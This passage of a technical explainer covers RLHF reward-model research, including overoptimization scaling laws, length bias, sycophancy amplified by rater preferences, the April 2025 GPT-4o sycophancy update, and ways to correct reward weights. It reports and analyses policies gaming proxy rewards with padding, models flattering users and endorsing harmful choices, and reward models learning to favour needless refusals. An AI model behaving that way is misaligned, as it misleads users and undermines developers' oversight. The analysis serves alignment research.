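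The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and this formula described it well:

gold reward = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. According to the formula, the gold reward peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and falls back to its starting level when d is e (about 2.7) times as large, which makes KL about 7.4 times as large.

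Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and the disagreement over β suggests that settings matter in other studies.

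Gao and colleagues also consider a case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. The gain in proxy reward then divides between the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. If raters in the example with intent and length don't care about length, its contribution to the reward is pure error. The contribution from intent has a variance of 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09, and the contribution from length has a variance of 0.3² × 4 = 0.36, so only a fifth of the gain in proxy reward would be a gain in the gold reward.

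Under these assumptions the gold reward would still never fall, but the measured gold reward did, so something else must also have happened. A correlation that held in the training data but not outside it, like the one between length and facts, would make the gold reward fall.

### Later work on overoptimization

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do not train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

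The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimization grows with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting:

gain in true reward ≤ s × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the reward is correct and follows a bell curve, the shift formula reaches the first part of this limit exactly, because the gain is s²/β and the KL divergence is s²/(2β²), so the gain equals s × √(2 × KL).

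The second part implies that moving the policy further is pointless once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log(pM). Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit slowly, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward grew with √(log M) as predicted, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than running PPO, and no people took part.

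The theory also assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A real reward model generalizes through factors, which lets it score new answers but also means that one wrong weight can make many scores wrong. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

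### How much of the reward gain is length

The formula predicts that a factor with high variance can account for most of the gain in reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO on three datasets, then grouped the answers from before and after PPO by similar length. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length.

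| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens before and after PPO | Gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | Website votes | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | Synthetic data | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The Stack answers started close to the maximum length, so the policy had less room to lengthen them.

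The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because few answers from before PPO were as long as those after it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong. WebGPT answers then averaged only 120 tokens, but the share of the gain not due to length was still 15%, compared with 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The stronger penalty limited how far the policy moved without consistently changing how much of the gain came from length, roughly as the shift formula implies.

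Raters' preference for length cannot explain this on its own. In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72. For RLCD, the longer answer won more often (63.1%), but the correlation was lower (0.67).

Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training to find out why. On most pairs, the models hardly learned to separate the two answers. When they did become confident, they usually favored the longer answer, including in most of the pairs they got confidently wrong. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of choices, so it may have learned little besides length. The correlation between length and reward also doesn't show how much weight a model gave to length itself, since longer answers may have scored well because of what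 the extra words contained.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting policies with the starting model:

| Dataset | PPO with reward model | PPO with length formula | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
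| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

PPO did about as well with the length formula as with the reward models. The judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave longer text than PPO with the length formula, and the judges liked it less.

Although the length formula rewarded only length, PPO with it must also have improved other factors that usually accompany length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer, but the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%.

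### Training on a few explicit factors

That improvement may not last. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) also used PPO to train policies with length as the only reward, but for up to 5,000 steps instead of at most 400. Every 500 steps, a 34-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the policy's answers. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising.

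We would expect this pattern if the added length is useful content at first and only padding later. The difference in training time also explains how two studies of length rewards could reach such different conclusions.

Kim and Seo then added other factors one at a time:

| Reward | What happened to the gold score |
|---|---|
| Length | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Length × lack of repetition | Rose, then fell less |
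| Length × lack of repetition × relevance to the question | Mostly kept rising |
| The same, with a different reward for questions that have a definite answer | Rose most consistently |

A program computed these factors. Length was the number of words divided by 100, lack of repetition was the share of three-word sequences that were unique, and relevance was the similarity between a language model's representations of the question and the answer. For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films a series has, the last reward left out length and used similarity to a reference answer. Relevance to the question did not work on its own either.

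Multiplying the factors worked better than adding them. With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for an irrelevant answer with enough extra words, but with a product, extra words add little reward when relevance is close to zero. The effect of each factor on the reward therefore depends on the other factors, and the linear reward in the shift formula can't represent this dependence.

The gold model had learned from AI feedback, so these results show which factors raise that model's scores over a long run of PPO, but not whether human raters would agree. The best of the four rewards also used reference answers, which gave it information about correctness that the other three lacked.

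### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

The shift formula describes where training would end up, but PPO rarely gets that far, so the speed of training also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward variance is low, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3), however accurate the reward model is.

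To test this, they took an existing reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked every pair of answers the same way but with smaller gaps between scores. They also trained five ordinary reward models on answer pairs labeled by the ground truth. They put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
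|---|---|---|
| Best-spread ordinary reward model | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Least-spread ordinary reward model | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate copy raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. With longer training, the ordinary models' advantage faded and the ground truth reward sometimes began to fall.

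After one pass, the gain in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is usually harmful. In a separate test with public reward models, training with the one that had the highest reward variance increased the score from that model the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

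The experiments used GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, instead of PPO.

Comparing factor rankings, as PROFILE does, would show no difference between the ground truth and its compressed copy, although a policy trained on the copy learns far more slowly.

The same reasoning applies to individual factors: if they are independent and the reward is linear, each contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the reward. Suppose a policy's answers to a question are equally accurate but differ in length. PPO then gets no signal to improve accuracy, even if the reward model weights accuracy correctly, but it can start increasing length at once if the reward model rewards length.

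### Sycophancy in raters, reward models and policies

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. It makes a useful test case because researchers have looked for it at every stage of RLHF.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing human comparisons, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

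The size of the raters' bias is less clear. On the counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time.

Even a slight bias could have a large effect on the policy. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55% of the time, and a reward model learns this exactly. Its scores for the two kinds of answer would differ by log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy would agree 55% of the time with β at 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time with β at 0.05.

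The effect also depends on the policy's starting point. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reference policy produces a yes-or-no behavior with probability p, the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is again a variance. If the policy almost never agrees with a particular false belief, a moderate reward for agreeing has little effect.

They also identify when raters' preferences make the reward favor agreement. This depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over every pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the average is positive and the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, the reward model will on average score agreement higher. Training under a strong enough KL penalty then makes the policy more sycophantic.

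PPO can make a policy agree less even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is outrageous and wins 1%. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.09), so PPO with a strong KL penalty would make the policy agree less.

The result reverses with the weaker penalties that developers use, because the policy can drop the outrageous answer and keep the polite ones. In this example, agreement increases at any β below about 10. So the average score of agreeing answers is a poor predictor of what PPO will do at a β of 0.05, because the highest-scoring ones matter more.

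### Whether training amplifies the bias in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

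They then had a supervised fine-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised one.

The selection experiment supports the idea that the reward determines the direction of change, and the PPO comparison is weaker evidence for it. The reward favored correction on most questions, so an overall increase depends on how large the score gaps were and how uncertain the policy was on each question. The experiments also start from finished reward models and do not measure the bias of the raters behind them.

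In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy through training in 13 openly available versions of models from five families. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, whereas every version with further training did. Because this further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, the finding alone does not show that reward models or PPO cause the behavior. Earlier measurements had found sycophancy in pretrained models, and Yao and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

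When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If an objection changes the policy's probabilities, this result is compatible with the idea that a confident policy is hard to move. A model may be nearly certain of its first answer, yet quite likely to back down once someone disagrees.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

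The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved a change to the reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions, including one user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not adequately covered sycophancy, and that it had gone ahead with the release despite internal testers' concerns.

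For example, suppose the main reward gives agreement a weight of −0.2, the users' ratings give it +0.5, and β is 0.05. If developers multiply the ratings by 0.3 before adding them to the main reward, the total weight is −0.05, and the odds of agreement fall to 37% of their original value. If they multiply the ratings by 0.5, the total weight is +0.05, and the odds rise to 2.7 times their original value.

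OpenAI was diagnosing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check its explanation. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone with a false belief may sincerely think that an answer confirming it is better. OpenAI's explanation fits this conjecture, because ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages, whereas the paid raters for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to other people's.

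## Correcting a reward model's factor weights

When developers find that a reward model gives a factor the wrong weight, they can change the comparisons it is trained on, change how it calculates scores, or use a better judge to correct the policy's answers. Depending on the developers' goal, a weight may be wrong because it differs from the raters' weight, or because it matches the raters' weight and they think the raters are mistaken.

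### Relabeling comparisons

Chatbot Arena users often chose a harmful answer over a refusal, so a reward model trained on their votes learns to give refusals low scores. To correct this, Movva and colleagues used WIMHF to find the comparisons in which one answer most clearly refused the request, then swapped the preferred and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of them.

They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the original and relabeled data and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% after 1,000 swaps, with no clear change in other areas such as math and following instructions. The paper's summary calls this a safety gain of 37%, but the gain is 37 percentage points. It measures how often the reward model picks the safe answer, which may differ from how safely a policy trained on it behaves.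 The repaired model still scored far below the benchmark's top model, which reached 96.7%.

Swapping labels has a much stronger effect than deleting them. In an invented example, users compared a refusal with a harmful answer 2,000 times and chose the harmful answer 1,600 times.

| Labels | Harmful answer preferred | Refusal preferred | Fitted score advantage of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
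| Original | 1,600 | 400 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 harmful choices deleted | 600 | 400 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 harmful choices swapped | 600 | 1,400 | −0.85 |

The method avoids the cost of new human labels, but it relies on the feature picking out the right comparisons. Movva and colleagues confirmed that in the strongest cases the model had correctly refused a toxic request. Weaker cases could include refusals of harmless requests, which users had good reason to reject. Swapping those labels would teach the reward model to favor needless refusals.

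The same 1,000 swaps also changed the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by Elo rating. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time. Developers who correct a reward model but test the resulting policy against the original votes could therefore mistake an improvement for a decline.

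Developers can prevent some of these problems before they collect any labels. WIMHF doesn't need raters' choices to find how answers differ, so developers can use it to check whether a planned set of comparisons varies in the factors that matter. For example, if answers mention sustainability only where it is irrelevant, developers can add questions where it is relevant.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

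Bharadwaj and colleagues added new comparisons instead of changing old ones. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then paired this version with the original preferred answer, which kept its label. They fine-tuned their reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

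Across the five factors, the reward models disagreed with most people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

| Factor | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

With only 100 test pairs per factor, the three smaller changes could be due to chance. But we would expect this method to worsen the result for structure. The original reward models already favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, and the new pairs trained them to favor both less.

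This happens because the researchers decided in advance which version should lose. Labels that always reject jargon don't indicate how large the penalty should be, so its size depends on how many pairs developers add and how long they train the reward model.

The design also makes the new pairs less informative than they could be. The rejected answer was already worse before GPT-4o added jargon to it, so a reward model can often order the pair correctly without changing the weight it gives jargon. Pairing two versions of the same answer, one with the added jargon and one without, would test that weight directly. If people labeled these pairs and developers kept every vote, including those of the minority who liked the jargon, the fitted penalty would be close to the right size. This would cost more because the current method needs no new human judgments for training.

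The correction could also make a reward model penalize GPT-4o's style, because only the rejected answer in each new pair is a GPT-4o rewrite. The tests would not detect this penalty, since both versions in each test pair were rewrites and it would cancel out. Training policies with the repaired reward models might have revealed it, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do so.

### Removing the effect of length

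Developers can also change the reward model's training objective without changing the comparisons. The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. This assumes that each extra token raises the score by the same amount, which may not be true.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead learn how the reward model's score varies with length. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict its score from the answer's length alone. In their example, scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off or fell slightly.

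Suppose length adds 1 point to the score over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A fixed penalty of 0.4 points per 100 tokens would have these effects:

| Tokens | Points due to length | Points left after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The 100-token answer still scores an undeserved 0.3 points higher than the 50-token one. The 300-token answer now scores 0.8 points lower than the 100-token one only because it is longer.

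In the last stage, Zhao and colleagues train the reward model with an extra term in its loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |correlation between r and the score predicted from length|

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is smallest when the predicted score gives no information about the actual one. The two networks train alternately, for eight steps each, so that the small network can learn any remaining relationship with length.

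The researchers tested this method on HH-RLHF comparisons, using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared the method with a fixed length penalty and with ODIN, which uses separate heads for length and quality. They then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons for DPO training, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policy with the supervised fine-tuned model. The win rates in the table correct for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

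| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy | Win rate after DPO | Average tokens after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 174 |

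Bias fitting produced the shortest answers and the highest win rate, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The results with Gemma2-9B were similar, though the win rate rose less, from 57.4% to 59.5%. The researchers did not test PPO, because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to settings. PPO might push answers to lengths that were rare in the training data, where the learned curve could be wrong.

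A gap between the first two accuracy columns doesn't prove that a reward model overvalues length, though Zhao and colleagues treat the smaller gap as a sign of success. In the earlier example, raters cared only about facts, and longer answers nearly always had more of them. A reward model with exactly the right weights would still agree with those raters about 94% of the time when they chose the longer answer and only 22% when they chose the shorter one. Their choices of the shorter answer were usually mistakes, and in those cases the model would prefer the longer answer.

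Removing all correlation with length could damage that reward model. Length and facts had a correlation of 0.95, so making the score uncorrelated with length would require giving length a weight of −0.95 for every 1 given to facts. The reward model would penalize length even though raters didn't care about it, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to about 57%. The real experiment lost little accuracy, which suggests that the problem was much milder there.

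According to the paper's limitations section, the correct correlation between reward and length may not be zero, because people often like detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and some users explicitly ask for length. Zhao and colleagues mention another method, ALBM, that adjusts the reward based on the prompt, which could help with these explicit requests.

A better target would be the relationship between length and the raters' own choices. Developers could estimate how the reward model's scores vary with length and how raters' choices do, then remove only the difference. To avoid treating useful detail as bias, they would need to account in both estimates for the content that the extra words add.

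### Separate scores with explicit weights

Developers who want to control several factors can give the reward model a separate head for each one and add up the results:

reward = (correctness weight × correctness score) + (clarity weight × clarity score) + …

ODIN is a simple version with two heads. Ratings like those in HelpSteer2 could train more heads. Developers can then see the weights and change them without retraining the reward model, but they have to pay for a rating on every factor. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the extra ratings may not make the reward model more accurate.

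Explicit weights control a factor only if the heads measure different things, which is hard to ensure because raters' opinions of one quality affect their ratings of others. Suppose a correctness head has learned to add 0.3 points for each unit of length. If developers weight correctness at 1 and length at 0, the reward still includes 0.3 points per unit of length. They would have to set the length weight to −0.3 to cancel it, and they would know to do this only if they had tested the correctness head with counterfactual pairs.

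A factor's influence on the reward depends on the scale of its head's scores as well as its weight. If correctness scores range from 0 to 1 and clarity scores from 0 to 10, clarity dominates the reward even when the weights are equal.

Rubric rewards also make the weights explicit, but a language model grades each criterion. A rubric for summaries might give three points for serving the same purpose as the post, two for containing no invented facts and one for staying under 60 words. A summary that has all six points gains nothing from extra words, so this reward can't keep rising with length as an ordinary reward model's score might. But once all of a policy's summaries earn full marks, PPO gets no signal for improving it further.

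The grader can apply preferences that the rubric leaves out. If it favors sycophancy as much as the language model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, it might give a flattering answer more points for helpfulness even if the rubric never mentions flattery. Developers who use rubrics therefore need to check the grader's factor weights as well as those written in the rubric.

### Who should set the weights

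The most direct way to set the weights is to estimate them from raters' choices, but the estimates will also reflect raters' mistakes unless the raters checked the facts before choosing.

Movva and colleagues relabeled the Arena votes because the preferred answers were unsafe. This did more than correct mistakes, since users may have known what they were choosing. The strongest reason to overrule them is that harmful answers can also hurt people who had no vote. Developers who overrule raters are no longer measuring raters' priorities, so they should say whose priorities the new weights represent.

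Preventing harm to others is a much weaker reason to overrule people's preferences about style. Some people like paragraphs and others like lists, so a single weight will disappoint one group. Movva and colleagues' method starts with shared weights, then learns individual adjustments only for features that developers have selected. They let the weight for paragraphs vary between people but kept other weights fixed. Learning all of a user's preferences could lead the model to repeat their political views back to them.

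Shared weights still depend on who the raters are. In the Community Alignment data, how much raters disliked answers about sustainability varied with their politics and country. Hiring a different mix of raters could therefore change the average weight.

### Using a better judge

The language models in PROFILE mostly ranked factors more like people when judging summaries than when writing them. Oh and colleagues used this difference in several small experiments, and in the first they tried to improve the models as judges.

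For each judge, the researchers chose a factor that it ranked higher than people did and added a sentence about that factor to its prompt. The Tulu policy trained with the smaller reward model put coherence first, so they wrote that coherence was not the main factor in a summary's quality. Mixtral tended to choose summaries with more off-topic facts, so they wrote that a summary should capture the post's main focus. For comparison, they also tried a sentence about a factor that the judge already ranked much as people did.

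| Judge | Agreement with people, no guidance | Guidance on a well-aligned factor | Guidance on a misaligned factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2.5 (13B reward model) | 52.9% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.1% | 64.4% | 66.4% |

These gains amount to about ten of the 200 pairs of summaries for Tulu and three for Mixtral. Oh and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. Tulu's gain would meet the usual standard for statistical significance only if the guidance changed whether the judge was right on about 20 pairs or fewer, and the paper does not report how many pairs changed.

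The method adds a single sentence to the prompt, but it works only for judges that follow written instructions. An ordinary reward model does not follow such instructions, although developers could train one on the improved judge's choices.

The next experiment used GPT-4o's judgments to improve summaries of 100 Reddit posts. A model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o picked the better one and explained why. The first model then used this feedback to write an improved summary. In a separate test, it wrote an improved version from the same two summaries without feedback.

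The researchers treated each revised summary as preferred to the original and calculated factor scores for the changes. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking of factors with people's ranking.

| Writer | Tau without feedback | Tau with GPT-4o's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| Tulu 2.5 (70B reward model) | −0.29 | 0.16 |

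GPT-4o's gain is equivalent to ordering about 12 more of the 45 pairs of factors the way people do. But even 0.45 is below the 0.511 needed for statistical significance with ten factors. The scores only measure which factors the revisions changed, so people might not have preferred the revised summaries.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. As printed in the appendix, the prompt with feedback included a sentence saying that a summary should serve the same purpose as the original post, the factor people ranked first. The prompts without feedback omitted this sentence. The omission could be a printing error, because the paper also says that the task description matched an earlier one, which included the sentence.

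One of the researchers read 30 of GPT-4o's explanations. Twenty mentioned whether the summary matched the post's intent, and ten mentioned length. None mentioned formality, which people ranked second. So a judge's choices can reflect people's priorities even when its feedback omits some of them.

This procedure improves individual answers without changing the policy, and each answer requires two drafts, a judgment and a revision. In the proceedings version, Oh and colleagues tried to make the improvement permanent. The Tulu policy trained with the larger reward model wrote summaries for scores of 1 to 5, compared them in pairs and ranked them by how often each won. They then fine-tuned the policy on 4,000 examples with the corrected scores and tested it on 500 new ones.

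The policy's tau as a writer rose from 0.111 to 0.156 because one more pair of factors was in the right order. Fine-tuning on answers that people preferred lowered it to −0.111. Oh and colleagues, who describe this work as preliminary, see this as evidence for using a model's own judgments, but none of these values is clearly different from zero. As a judge, the policy had also agreed with people on only about half of summary pairs, so its corrections were probably unreliable.

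### Checking whether a repair worked

A repaired reward model may do well on the factor that developers targeted and still train a worse policy. A thorough check would follow these steps:

1. Before the repair, collect human judgments that developers will use only for testing. Include ordinary comparisons and counterfactual pairs, both for the target factor and for others.
2. Estimate the reward model's factor weights before and after the repair, and compare their size with the raters' weights.
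3. Train one policy with the original reward model and another with the repaired one, using the same starting model and prompts.
4. Measure how each factor changed in the two policies' answers, and ask new raters which answers they prefer.
5. Look for factors that changed unexpectedly.

With 100 judged pairs, the margin of error for the share of people who choose one version is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the side effects in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. With 1,000 pairs, it is about 3 points.

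Developers should also compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Correcting the factor weights can change the spread of the reward model's scores, so with the same β, one policy might move much further from the reference than the other.

Removing one factor can make others change more, even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a reward depends on three independent factors, and developers repair the reward model by setting the length weight to zero. They then lower β until the new policy reaches the same KL divergence as the old one. The last two columns show how far each factor moves, in standard deviations:

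| Factor | Weight before repair | Variance | Change before repair | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Use of lists | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The policy now serves the user's purpose better, but its use of lists also increases by nearly twice as much as before. If the weight for lists was slightly too high, overuse of lists could become the policy's most obvious fault, even though the error once seemed harmless.

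A fixed set of factors might miss some changes in the policy, such as greater use of lists. To find such changes, developers could pair answers from the old and new policies and run WIMHF on the differences, which doesn't require human labels. If WIMHF finds that the new policy uses far more lists, people can judge counterfactual pairs of answers with and without lists to show whether the change is an improvement or a new error.
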